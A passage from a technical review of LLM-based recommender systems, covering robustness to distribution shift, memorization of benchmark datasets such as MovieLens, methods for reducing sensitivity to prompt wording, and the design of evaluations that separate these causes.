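total loss = L + λ × (sum of MMD over pairs of groups)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar outputs are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. It is zero when both groups have the same distribution of outputs. The weight λ sets how much the MMD penalty counts compared with learning the users' choices. If the model relies on the link between masks and dumbbells, its outputs will differ between lockdown and ordinary periods, and the penalty pushes it towards patterns that hold in both.

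The weak point is the clustering, because the groups may reflect tastes instead of outside conditions. If one group consists mostly of horror fans, whose choices are easy to predict, the penalty discourages the model from being more confident about them. Zhao and colleagues show that their clusters partly follow item popularity on Yelp and time on MovieLens, which is encouraging but does not rule out this problem.

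Averaged over four accuracy measures, CausalDPO beat its strongest rival by 22% under the popularity shift, 16% on later ratings and 13% under the exposure shift. It added 20% to training time. The paper's other experiments help to show where the gains came from. These are the HR@10 values on shifted data:

| Training | Yelp (popularity) | MovieLens 10M (later ratings) | Book-Crossing (exposure) |
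|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.47% | 0.55% | 0.52% |
| Ordinary DPO | Not reported | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| CausalDPO | 1.53% | 0.61% | 0.64% |
| Best rival method | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.59% |

Ordinary DPO did worse than fine-tuning alone, which supports the diagnosis. DMPO's results also support it. DMPO nearly matched BIGRec on ordinary book data, but under the exposure shift its hit rate was about a third of BIGRec's. The penalty more than made up for this loss.

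The gain over fine-tuning alone is much smaller than the gain over ordinary DPO on both films and books, and it is only 4% on Yelp. Even the untrained model had a higher hit rate on Yelp than every rival method, so the 22% advantage there is hard to attribute to the causal method.

These hit rates are also very low. If each of the 71,567 MovieLens users counted once, the difference between 0.61% and 0.55% would be about 43 hits, with a standard error of roughly 29. In the paper's comparison of training stages, CausalDPO scores 0.58% on the same data, so confirming the gain would require repeated training runs.

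### Using a language model only during training

GenCAR also tries to separate lasting preferences from temporary conditions, but it uses a language model only to write training examples. A small conventional model first splits each user's profile into a stable part and a part that depends on conditions, then finds the five catalogue items closest to the stable part. DeepSeek-Chat receives these items with a description of the new conditions and suggests other items from the catalogue. The method discards suggestions too far from the user's stable preferences and trains the small model to rank the rest higher.

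Adding these examples raised the small model's recall over ten recommendations from 0.086 to 0.095 on later film ratings, from 0.064 to 0.076 on coats and from 0.0046 to 0.0066 on books. These are averages over three random seeds, and recall improved in all nine individual comparisons. On coats, Wang and colleagues also tried adding the same number of randomly chosen examples. Recall was 0.064 with the random examples and 0.072 with the language model's, so the content of the suggestions mattered as well as their number.

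The gains did not extend to the games service Steam, where only 38% of users had suggestions. The standard method scored 0.0409 there, compared with 0.0411 without it. A variant designed to keep suggested games in the list scored 0.0449.

GenCAR needs a description of the new conditions, which a service may have before a planned launch but not before a pandemic. CausalDPO needs no description, but it assumes that the variation within the training data resembles the change to come. GenCAR responds in under a millisecond per user, compared with 5.4 seconds for TallRec, but it cannot interpret a typed request because it responds without the language model. The GenCAR and CausalDPO papers used different data and measures, so their gains cannot be ranked.

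GenCAR also has a promised limit on the share of unsuitable recommendations it serves. An item counts as unsuitable if the language model gave it a low score, so the limit concerns agreement with that model rather than with users. In the tests, GenCAR kept only 1% to 7% of the candidates.

Other methods change the training data or the training objective. *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to delete recorded interactions that do not seem to reflect lasting preferences, then trains a conventional recommender on the rest. The language model assesses each interaction using descriptions of the user and the item and another model's score for how stable the link between them is across conditions. It may still delete an unusual interaction that reflects a genuine preference.

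Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, train a recommender to minimize its loss on the worst-case data distribution within a set distance of the training data. They found that the usual form of this approach gives too much weight to erroneous records, because those produce large losses. With more than 20% noise, this form did worse than a plain recommender.

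### Whether the test shifts resemble real ones

CausalDPO's film test contains less change over time than its name suggests. It tests on the latest 20% of each user's ratings, so one user's test period overlaps with another's training period. The model therefore trains on some ratings made after those it is tested on, as it does under leave-one-out. In both MovieLens datasets that Volodkevich and colleagues examined, the median user was active for about an hour. If MovieLens 10M is similar, half of the users gave their test ratings within about an hour of their first rating.

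The book test has a different problem, which is that some of its correct answers are another model's predictions. Nobody has a record of what readers would think of every book, so Zhao and colleagues filled in missing test ratings with matrix factorization, a conventional recommendation method. A recommender can therefore score well by making mistakes similar to that method's. The coat data in the GenCAR test are better in this respect because users rated coats they had not selected themselves, but the data cover only 290 users and 300 coats.

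The popularity tests measure whether a recommender can find obscure items when users choose them as often as popular ones. This is useful for a service that wants to promote its back catalogue. When users suddenly all want the same new series, the change is in the opposite direction, and a method that has learned to discount popularity might do worse.

Each of these tests also changes the records of a single dataset while keeping the prompt template the same. A service that opens in another country gets new users, new titles and new ways of phrasing requests all at once, and its old records contain little information about any of them.

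## Test data the model has already seen

A test on new users is valid only if the recommender has not seen their choices. With a conventional recommender, the tester can ensure this by keeping those records out of training. A language model has already been trained on web text, which may include the test data. MovieLens 1M has been free to download for more than 20 years, and many tutorials and code repositories contain parts of it. If a model trained on the whole file, holding out some users or splitting the ratings by date does not make the test data new to it.

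### Knowing films, the item list or the ratings

MovieLens 1M has separate files for films, users and ratings. A model could know a lot about films without having seen any of these files, so it matters what exactly it has learned:

| What the model knows | Example | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Films in general | People who like *Alien* often like *Blade Runner* | Raises accuracy fairly, because it would help real users too |
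| The dataset's item list | Which 3,883 films it contains and how it spells their titles | Helps the model avoid films that would count as misses |
| Particular users' ratings | User 2,310 gave *Alien* five stars | Reveals the answers |

General knowledge of films is a main reason to use a language model as a recommender. *SimUSER* (2025), which has language models play users and rate films, found larger errors on films whose genre the model could not name. Knowing the item list is a smaller advantage, which conventional recommenders share because they choose only from the catalogue. Of these kinds of knowledge, only knowledge of the ratings directly reveals the test answers.

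### How much models can recall

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested nine models, all now old. They showed each model a few records from MovieLens 1M and asked it to complete others. The first three columns of figures count exact matches:

- For films, the model had to give the title that belongs to a film's number.
- For users, it had to give the gender, age group, occupation and ZIP code that belong to a user's number.
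- For ratings, it had to give the number of the next film in a user's record, but not the score.

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models recommended 50 films based on part of each user's history. It shows how often the first recommendation was a film from the hidden part of that history.

| Model | Films | Users | Ratings | HR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
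| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | 15.8% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

The often-quoted figure of about 80% for GPT-4o therefore applies to film titles. The figure for ratings, which a recommendation test hides from the model, is 9.4%.

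Across the nine models, HR@1 has a correlation of about 0.75 with recall of films and 0.25 with recall of ratings. The correlation with recall of ratings rises to 0.76 without Llama 3.3 70B, which recalled the fewest ratings but recommended almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nine models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the correlations can't show that recall caused the accuracy, because larger models tend to both recall more and recommend better. *Filling the Gaps* (2026) also found that common measures of how well a model knows an item are only weakly related to how well it ranks that item.

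Di Palma and colleagues could easily have run a more direct check, because their recommendation prompt included the user's MovieLens number, which contains no information about taste. If accuracy fell when they changed the number but kept the same history, the model must have been using memorized records.

The rates for users and ratings are also in doubt. The smallest model could give the ZIP codes and other details of 11% of users but the titles of only 2% of films, which is odd because film titles are all over the web. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) retested the two smallest Llama models with software that searches for better prompts. Recall of films rose to 18% for the 1B model and 26% for the 3B model, but recall of users and ratings was below 0.1%.

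*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) also found very little recall of individual choices. Given all but the last of a MovieLens user's interactions, Llama 3 8B named the last one for 0.03% of users, Mistral 7B for 0.18% and GPT-OSS-120B for 0.22%. Picking one of the 3,883 films at random would succeed for about 0.03% of users. On Amazon books and beauty products, the researchers found no recall.

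*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models only the text of film requests from Reddit and checked whether they named at least one film suggested in the replies. The 2B, 4B and 9B models did so for 5.8%, 12.6% and 18.6% of requests. These rates are upper limits on memorization, because a model that recommends well will sometimes suggest the same film as a Reddit user without having memorized the replies.

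None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gan and Dong used on MovieLens 1M, so it is unknown whether memorization contributed to the models' hit rates of 79% to 90%.

### Why detection is difficult

Failing to extract a record does not prove that the model never saw it, because extraction depends on the prompt. Changing the prompt raised the extraction rate for the same Llama model from 2% to 18%.

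Colacicco and colleagues also trained a program to separate real records from invented ones using the model's internal activations. It was right for 92% to 94% of film titles but only 51% to 53% of users and ratings, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers point out that the film result may just mean that the model can tell real titles from made-up ones. Real films that are missing from MovieLens would be a better comparison than invented titles such as "Storymanji".

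Another common method, according to *Test of Time* (2025), is to reword test questions and check whether performance falls. This is a problem for robustness studies because a paraphrase test alone doesn't show whether the fall is due to the model having already seen the questions or to ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### An experiment with deliberate leakage

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, avoided having to detect whether a model had seen test data by exposing one to it themselves. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, on a random tenth of MovieLens 1M, including a tenth of its test records. They fine-tuned other versions on data from six unrelated datasets, such as news clicks and location check-ins, or on a mixture of MovieLens and unrelated data. They then built the same recommenders on the original and fine-tuned models.

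Their measure was AUC, the probability that a recommender scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for three recommenders on MovieLens 1M:

| Data added to the model | TALLRec | CoLLM-MF | BinLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.738 |
| MovieLens 1M only | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Six other datasets only | 0.523 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
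| Both | 0.622 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

Exposure to MovieLens raised all three scores, and exposure to the other datasets lowered them. Exposure to the mixture lowered TALLRec's accuracy but raised that of the other two, which also use signals from a conventional recommender. On Amazon books, the mixture reversed the ranking of two methods. BinLLM led PersonPrompt by 0.821 to 0.721 before exposure and trailed it by 0.746 to 0.771 afterwards.

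Training on text in an unfamiliar format may have disrupted the model, so the losses may have little to do with leakage. Among the other datasets, Epinions has the same format as MovieLens and barely changed the scores when used alone, while two with different formats lowered them.

The best evidence of memorization comes from comparing test records that leaked with those that didn't. After exposure to MovieLens, BinLLM's AUC rose by 29.3% on the leaked user-film pairs and by 2.6% on the rest. For books, the gains were 11.1% and 1.0%. If the model had learned about users' tastes in general, both groups should have improved by similar amounts.

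However, with a tenth of the test pairs leaked, these figures imply an overall gain of roughly 5% on films, while the paper's table shows 14.6% for BinLLM. Zhang and colleagues say they drew a new leaked sample for the table, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The results for newer models are also less clear than the paper suggests. With Llama 3.1 70B, the mixture lowered BinLLM's AUC by 1.4% on films and raised it by 1.5% on books, the opposite of its effects with Vicuna. The paper reports no repeated runs, so changes this small could be due to chance.

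The experiment shows that leaked answers can inflate a score, but not how much they inflate scores in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower limit, because they updated only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights could lead the model to memorize more. But they also trained the model on the leaked data just before the test, whereas in ordinary training those records would be a tiny part of the training text.

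### How memorization distorts robustness tests

Memorization can make a recommender look less robust to new users than it is. Suppose the model has memorized the answers for a share m of the original test users and has a hit rate of h for the others. If it has memorized nothing about the new users and its hit rate for them is h′, the measured loss is:

loss = m(1 − h) + (h − h′)

With m = 10%, h = 20% and h′ = 18%, the hit rate falls from 28% to 18%. Eight of those ten percentage points come from losing the memorized answers, and two from the change of users.

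A test that shifts from popular to obscure films can have the same problem. GPT-4o recalled 89% of titles in the most popular fifth of MovieLens 1M but 64% in the least popular fifth.

Memorization can distort the results of a paraphrase test in either direction. If the model recalls a user's hidden film whatever the wording, its hit rate will look stable even if its recommendations would otherwise change with the prompt. But if recall depends on seeing "Matrix, The (1999)" exactly as it appears in the dataset, changing it to "The Matrix" will lower accuracy even though the model can identify the film equally well from either title. This drop might have contributed to the advantage of original titles in Goksu and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has tested this.

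Title matching can add to the advantage of a model that has already seen the test data. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* accepts a title only if it is more than 90% similar to one in the dataset, and excludes the rest from the evaluation. A model that has memorized the dataset's spelling of a film's title can therefore get credit for recommending the film, while a model that uses the film's usual title may not.

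Fine-tuning creates another kind of memorization. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on Amazon purchases and compared it with TIGER, a recommender that does not start from a pretrained language model. Qwen relied more than TIGER on items that had directly followed one of the user's items in the training data. In five of six comparisons, its relative gain over TIGER was larger for users whose hidden item was one of these. The model learned only from data it was allowed to use, so this is not leakage, but its advantage may shrink in a population that buys things in a different order.

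### Recent, private and renamed data

The simplest remedy is to test on choices that people made after the model's training ended. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), for example, built user profiles for a video service from data up to 31 March 2026 and tested them on viewing from 1 to 27 April. This works only for models trained before April, and later models may train on such data once they are public.

Recent test data also contain recent items, which may be missing from the model's training data. *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) found that language models recommend newer films less well. A model can therefore score lower on recent data because its training data had too little information about the films, as well as because they didn't include the test answers.

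*Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on Reddit film requests. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.196 on requests from before its training cutoff and 0.167 on later ones. The paper reports no significant decline and suggests that newer films may explain the difference. However, if the ranges it prints are 95% confidence intervals, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is significant. Both newer films and memorization are plausible explanations.

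A model can't have seen private data on the web, but other researchers can't check results based on such data. Hidden tests are a compromise between private and public data. For the hidden test in *ORBIT*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected browsing histories from consenting adults in the United States and replaced each page with a similar one from a public collection of 87 million. This protects privacy but alters the items, and only 1,024 browsing sessions remained after filtering, too few to detect small differences in accuracy.

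A model can still memorize private data during fine-tuning. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained Llama 3 8B on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei to generate the next headline a reader would open. The model tended to reproduce headlines more closely when they appeared more often in the data. It also returned the same garbled headline for 25,840 of 193,815 different prompts (13%), which is a failure to respond to differences between prompts.

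Renaming the items takes less work. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) does this in a test of reasoning about countries, so that models have to rely on the facts supplied. But in a recommendation test, a false title also prevents the model from using legitimate knowledge of the film. If the prompt adds a plot summary to make up for this, the model may identify the film from the summary.

A drop in performance after renaming is not a measure of memorization, because renaming can affect performance for other reasons too. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced names with placeholders in several general tests. Llama 3.1 gained 8 percentage points on one test, while scores fell most on a test of how well models use retrieved documents.

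New names that preserve the similarities between items may help. *PGPO* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the words describing films and books in this way to protect privacy, and accuracy stayed close to that with the original words. But the recommenders it tested could learn about the items from interaction data. A model that works from the prompt alone can't make up for the loss of a familiar title in this way.

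For a test of new users, it is better to ask new people to rate old films. The model can still use what it learned about the films in training, but the new ratings have never been online. Collecting them need not be expensive. He et al. paid $0.40 for each browsing history that passed their first checks, or about $1,100 for 2,682 histories. Testers would have to keep the new ratings private and check that the service running the model doesn't use prompts for training.

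## Training and prompting methods that reduce sensitivity to wording

The wording of a recommendation prompt comes partly from the developer, who writes the instruction, and sometimes from users, who type requests of their own. A developer can keep the instruction stable by never changing it, but can't control how users write. The methods below either train the model to react less to wording or change the prompts it receives. (InvariRank, PromptShift's reranker and CausalDPO address candidate order, stated identity and changed conditions instead.)

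### Fine-tuning on many wordings

A model trained on a single prompt template may come to depend on that template's exact words. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used data on films, games and music to fine-tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on each of four equivalent templates. They then tested every version with all four templates, and each was most accurate with the one it was trained on.

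The simplest remedy is to vary the template during training. Goksu and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MovieLens 1M, in work presented in November 2026. They used 37 templates in six families:

| Family | Templates | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8 | 30% |
| Explicit list of rules | 7 | 25% |
| Emphasis on the user's preferences | 7 | 20% |
| Emphasis on the output format | 6 | 15% |
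| Compressed phrasing | 5 | 7% |
| Misspelled instructions | 4 | 3% |

Each of the 99,900 recommendation examples received one template, so the training set did not grow. The template did not change the films in the history or the target list. The researchers also varied the history's punctuation, for example by using commas or arrows.

They then tested 4,995 users with five prompts: a reference version, a paraphrase, a change to the instruction, a change of format and a compact version. Decoding was greedy, and both models used normalized titles:

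| | Without varied templates | With 37 templates |
|---|---|---|
| HR@10 | 9.89% | 10.67% |
| Gap in HR@10 between best and worst prompt | 2.18 points | 0.26 points |
| Jaccard similarity to the reference prompt's list | 0.680 | 0.749 |
| Repeated films within lists | 10.56% | 8.01% |

The gap in accuracy almost disappeared, shrinking to 0.26 points, or 13 users. If a rewording removed a hit for 70 users and added one for 70 others on average, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12. Rewording still replaced about 1.4 films in ten, down from 1.9. The paper doesn't report how much the lists change when the same prompt is rerun, so some of the remaining change may have nothing to do with wording.

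Each column comes from a single training run. The rise in HR@10 is about 39 users, which a different random seed alone might produce. The gap between prompts changed much more, falling from 109 users to 13, but only repeated training would show how much such gaps vary between seeds.

It is also unclear whether the model had seen the test wordings in training. The paper calls them a separate set, but does not list them or state that they were excluded from training. Even if they were new, they resemble the training families, as a compact prompt does compressed phrasing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle requests that users write themselves.

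In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran a harder test outside recommendation. They fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. When each training batch used a single template but templates varied across batches, the score with the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B, but fell from 0.519 to 0.493 on Llama 3.1 8B.

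Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst templates was 56% of the mean score after training on one template per dataset, and 40% to 47% with the methods that used several. Varied templates therefore helped much less on new tasks than in the MovieLens test, where the task stayed the same.

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend using one template per batch, because different templates pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions. But putting all the templates for an example in the same batch gave almost the same average score on the worst template (0.441 against 0.442).

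### Penalizing disagreement between wordings

Training on many templates teaches the model the right answer under each wording, but never compares its outputs under two wordings. Consistency training does. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, proposed a version called PPCL, which minimizes:

L = λ₁L_C + λ₂L_P + λ₃L_JS

L_C and L_P are the ordinary training losses for the original request and its paraphrase. They fall as the model gives the correct output a higher probability. L_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, and the λs set the weight of each term. If the distributions are p and q, and m is their average, the divergence is:

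JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and at most 0.69. Suppose the model is choosing between two films. If one wording gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If the probabilities are 51% and 49% under one wording and the reverse under the other, it is only 0.0002, although greedy decoding picks a different film each time. The penalty therefore mainly corrects confident disagreements. It has little effect on near-ties, which may account for many of the changes in recommendation lists.

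Qiang and colleagues tested PPCL on requests to voice assistants. The model had to identify what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm, and the details, such as the time. On average, PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to reworded or misheard requests in identifying what the user wanted, and 69% in identifying the details. It also beat training on reworded examples without the penalty, even though it used only a tenth as many of those examples.

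In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, PPCL seldom beat training on many templates. On Llama 3.2 1B, it had the lowest divergence on familiar tasks, but on new tasks its divergence was 0.088, compared with 0.070 for the model trained on one template per dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL was more accurate than the other methods when the model only had to choose from a fixed set of answers (58.7% against 54.5% to 56.5%). That task resembles ranking a candidate list, but PPCL had no such advantage on the other three models.

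Neither paper tests recommendation. The closest work is *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning with the aim of keeping the information in business recommendations and advice the same across user characteristics such as gender. It does not cover lists of catalogue items.

Making a model more consistent can also make it less accurate. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same. On maths questions, the average standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across three wordings fell from 0.26 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 68.5%. The other two models became more accurate, though one, Mistral 7B, became slightly less consistent.

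Errors in the training paraphrases would also be a risk in recommendation. If "a slow thriller" is paired with "a thriller" and training penalizes different outputs for the two, the model learns to ignore the word "slow".

### Training against difficult paraphrases

Both kinds of training depend on the paraphrases that developers supply. Fu and Barez instead search for difficult ones inside the model, building on their finding that the worst paraphrases tend to have hidden states far from those of the original request. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, alternates between two steps:

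1. Keep the model's weights fixed and find the largest change δ to the hidden states that alters the loss on the correct answer by no more than ε. In symbols, maximize ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε, where J is the loss.
2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights to reduce J(δ), so that the model gives the correct answer despite the change.

The limit ε is meant to preserve the meaning, because a true paraphrase should not make the correct answer much less likely.

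Fu and Barez trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on general instructions, and a judge model compared the answers with GPT-4's. Under the least favourable wording of each request, the win rate was 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs no written paraphrases and no extra computation when the model is in use, but finding δ takes extra computation during training.

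They did not test recommendation, where the limit on the loss may not ensure that a prompt keeps its meaning. Suppose the correct film has a probability of 2% with the user's history and 1.5% without it. Erasing the history would then raise the loss by only 0.29. If ε were larger than that, the method could treat the prompt with the history erased as a paraphrase and train the model to recommend films without it.

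### Rewriting requests into a standard form

Developers who cannot fine-tune a model can standardize the requests it receives. A language model extracts the user's preferences and conditions, then writes them in a fixed order and vocabulary, such as "genre: comedy; length: under two hours; exclude: horror". The recommender receives the standardized request with the user's interaction history. If two wordings produce the same standardized request, the recommender's prompts are identical, and its outputs vary only as they would between repeated runs of one prompt. This method takes one extra model call per request.

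The rewriting step can itself be sensitive to wording. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) used a small classifier to assign requests to standard intents. The classifier's consistency on the request dataset MASSIVE was 89.4%, and adding a consistency penalty did not improve it (89.0%).

The form may also omit part of the user's request. A form with fields for genre, period and length has no field for "raw", the kind of film requested in Lacalamita's example, so the list could become more stable because it no longer reflects what the user wanted.

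The rewriting prompt in *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) is a partial safeguard. It includes instructions to keep all relevant information, state whether any was added, and rate how plausible each added assumption is, though a model may not follow them reliably. Sending the original request along with the form would better preserve the user's preferences, but its wording could then influence the recommendations again.

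Kusano and colleagues tested a looser form of rewriting that keeps the original text in the conversation. They first instruct the model to rephrase and expand the task without losing information, then request the final ranking in a second message. In their example, the model summarizes a purchase history as a strong interest in action films, especially the Bourne series, and in highly rated comedies. This method slightly improved accuracy on the three cheaper models described earlier. However, the experiment did not measure stability, and a free-form summary may vary with the wording.

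### Merging lists from several wordings

A service can also run several wordings of a request and combine the results:

1. Write five paraphrases that keep every stated preference.
2. Obtain a list for each.
3. Combine the lists with a Borda count, giving no points to items missing from a list.

This needs five recommendation calls instead of one, plus a call to write the paraphrases. The five can run at the same time, so the wait need not be five times as long.

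Merging a model's rankings from several wordings of a prompt removes occasional odd results but does little for near-ties. Suppose the model ranks film A above film B under 90% of wordings. Two randomly chosen wordings then agree on the order 82% of the time, while two majority votes over five wordings each agree 98% of the time. If the model ranks A above B under only 60% of wordings, voting raises agreement from 52% to just 57%.

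The tests of item order showed that combining rankings from shuffled candidate lists made the results more stable, but no comparable test with reworded requests was found. Merging rankings from different paraphrases could also override a real preference. If only one of five paraphrases keeps the word "slow", films chosen for their slow pace get points from only one of the five lists.

### Choosing a prompt for each user

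Some methods adapt the prompt to each user rather than reduce the effect of wording. *Reinforced Prompt Personalization for Recommendation with Large Language Models* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the prompt into the model's role, the viewing history, guidance on reasoning and the output format. Its method, RPP, trains a program to choose how many of the most recent films to include in the history and a prepared sentence for each of the other parts. The recommender then ranks the candidates, and the accuracy of the ranking serves as the reward for the next round of choices. Each round needs another call to the recommender, whose weights do not change.

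Shortening the history can remove evidence of a lasting preference. If the program includes only this week's two comedies, the recommender has no record that the user has watched westerns for years. The reward also depends only on accuracy, so training does not encourage stable lists.

LRPRec, a method from Zheng and colleagues, replaces the word tokens of the written instruction with 38 learned vectors. It first fine-tunes the recommender and then freezes it. The model reads the user's history once to produce a summary vector, and a small trained layer converts this vector and adds it to each of the 38. A penalty keeps the shared vectors close to the word embeddings they started from.

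They compared the methods by how often each picked the right item from 20 candidates, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Films | Games | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten prompt | 44.6% | 50.3% | 45.9% |
| RPP | 43.1% | 50.5% | 45.2% |
| LRPRec without the user's vector | 45.0% | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| LRPRec | 49.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

Replacing the words alone added less than half a point, so almost all of LRPRec's gain comes from the user's vector. The method needs access to the model's internals and one extra pass over each new or updated history.

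Zheng and colleagues describe LRPRec as robust because its accuracy was similar whichever of four templates supplied the starting words. But a service can also keep the instruction constant by using one handwritten template for everyone. The experiment included no requests typed by users, which LRPRec would still have to process as ordinary text.

Choosing one prompt for a whole dataset takes less computation. *Are Longer Prompts Always Better?* (2024) found in 450 experiments on five datasets that choosing prompts to suit the dataset improved accuracy.

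### Comparing the methods

This table includes only evidence from recommendation, and "none found" marks the gaps:

| Method | Stability of lists | Accuracy | Responsiveness | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many templates | Jaccard rose from 0.680 to 0.749 | HR@10 rose from 9.89% to 10.67% | None found | Little beyond ordinary fine-tuning |
| Consistency penalty | None found | None found | None found | Two wordings per training example |
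| Difficult paraphrases inside the model | None found | None found | None found | Extra training computation |
| Rewriting | None found | NDCG@3 rose by 0.013–0.028 with free-form rephrasing | None found | One call per request |
| Merging lists | None found | None found | None found | One call per extra wording, plus paraphrasing |
| RPP | None found | Within 1.5 points of the best handwritten prompt | None found | Training, then a call per round |
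| LRPRec | None found | About 4 to 5 points above the best handwritten prompt | None found | Training, then one pass per new history |

Developers who already fine-tune their recommender have good reason to start with varied templates, which take little extra work and have produced at least one encouraging result. Those who use a commercial model can either rewrite each prompt into a standard form or merge the results from several paraphrases. Rewriting needs fewer model calls, but it loses any preference that the standard form omits. With merging, the preference remains in any paraphrase that includes it.

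## Designing an evaluation that separates the causes

After trying one of these methods, a developer needs to test whether it worked. Suppose a film service built its recommender with one prompt template and records from users under 40. It now plans to let people type their own requests and to open to older users. If the hit rate falls from 40% to 26%, the cause could be the wording, the new users or the combination of the two. A test can separate these causes only if it varies the wording and the user group independently.

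### Crossing users and wordings

In a crossed design, users from both groups receive every wording. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Original wording | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 40** | 40% | 38% |
| **40 and over** | 34% | 26% |

Rewording lowers the hit rate by 2 percentage points among younger users and 8 among older ones. The difference, 6 points, is the interaction between wording and group. A developer who tested new wordings only on younger users, and older users only with the original wording, would add the 2-point loss from rewording to the 6-point loss from the change of group and expect a hit rate of 32% for older users who write their own requests. The actual rate is 26%.

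The size of an interaction depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. A fall in hit rate from 40% to 20% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 10% to 5%, but both halve the rate. A report should therefore give all four hit rates.

For the film service, the steps could be:

1. Choose 500 users from each group and test the recommender on films that both groups chose in the same weeks, after the development data end. To measure the effect of the period too, add earlier choices by both groups.
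2. Keep the older group out of training, prompt tuning and the choice of settings, and check that the model has not memorized the test data.
3. Write ten wordings and check them before anyone sees a result.
4. Run each wording twice for each user, in random order over several days. This produces 20,000 lists.
5. Keep the catalogue, parser and model version the same throughout, and save the raw outputs.

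Each condition needs at least two runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, points out that evaluators cannot calculate a test's noise level from one run per condition.

### Writing and checking paraphrases

Real requests are the most natural source of wordings, and a service with a search box can sample them from its logs. But most pairs of real requests are not paraphrases, because two people rarely want exactly the same thing. Researchers can get closer to paraphrases by describing one situation to many people and asking each to write a request, as SparkToro did with headphones.

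Writers can also reword a given request. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested older models on general language tasks, with 7 to 12 human-written instructions for each. Performance varied with the wording, as it did with machine-written instructions.

Language models make it easy to produce many paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000, and a person judged 90% of them correct for one set of tasks and 84% for another. But one model's paraphrases tend to resemble each other, and Lacalamita warns that its versions of a dialect can be caricatures. Fixed rules, such as deleting every "the", give exact control over the changes but can produce sentences that nobody would write. Using several sources is safer than using one, provided the evaluation reports results for each source separately.

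Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, recommends six to ten wordings and, before data collection, has two experts confirm that they are equivalent. For a film request, the checkers can list every stated detail, such as genre, length and exclusions, and look for each one in the paraphrase. They can then judge whether someone who sent the original could reasonably reject a good answer to the paraphrase. Mixing in a few paraphrases that add a constraint shows whether the checkers notice changes in meaning.

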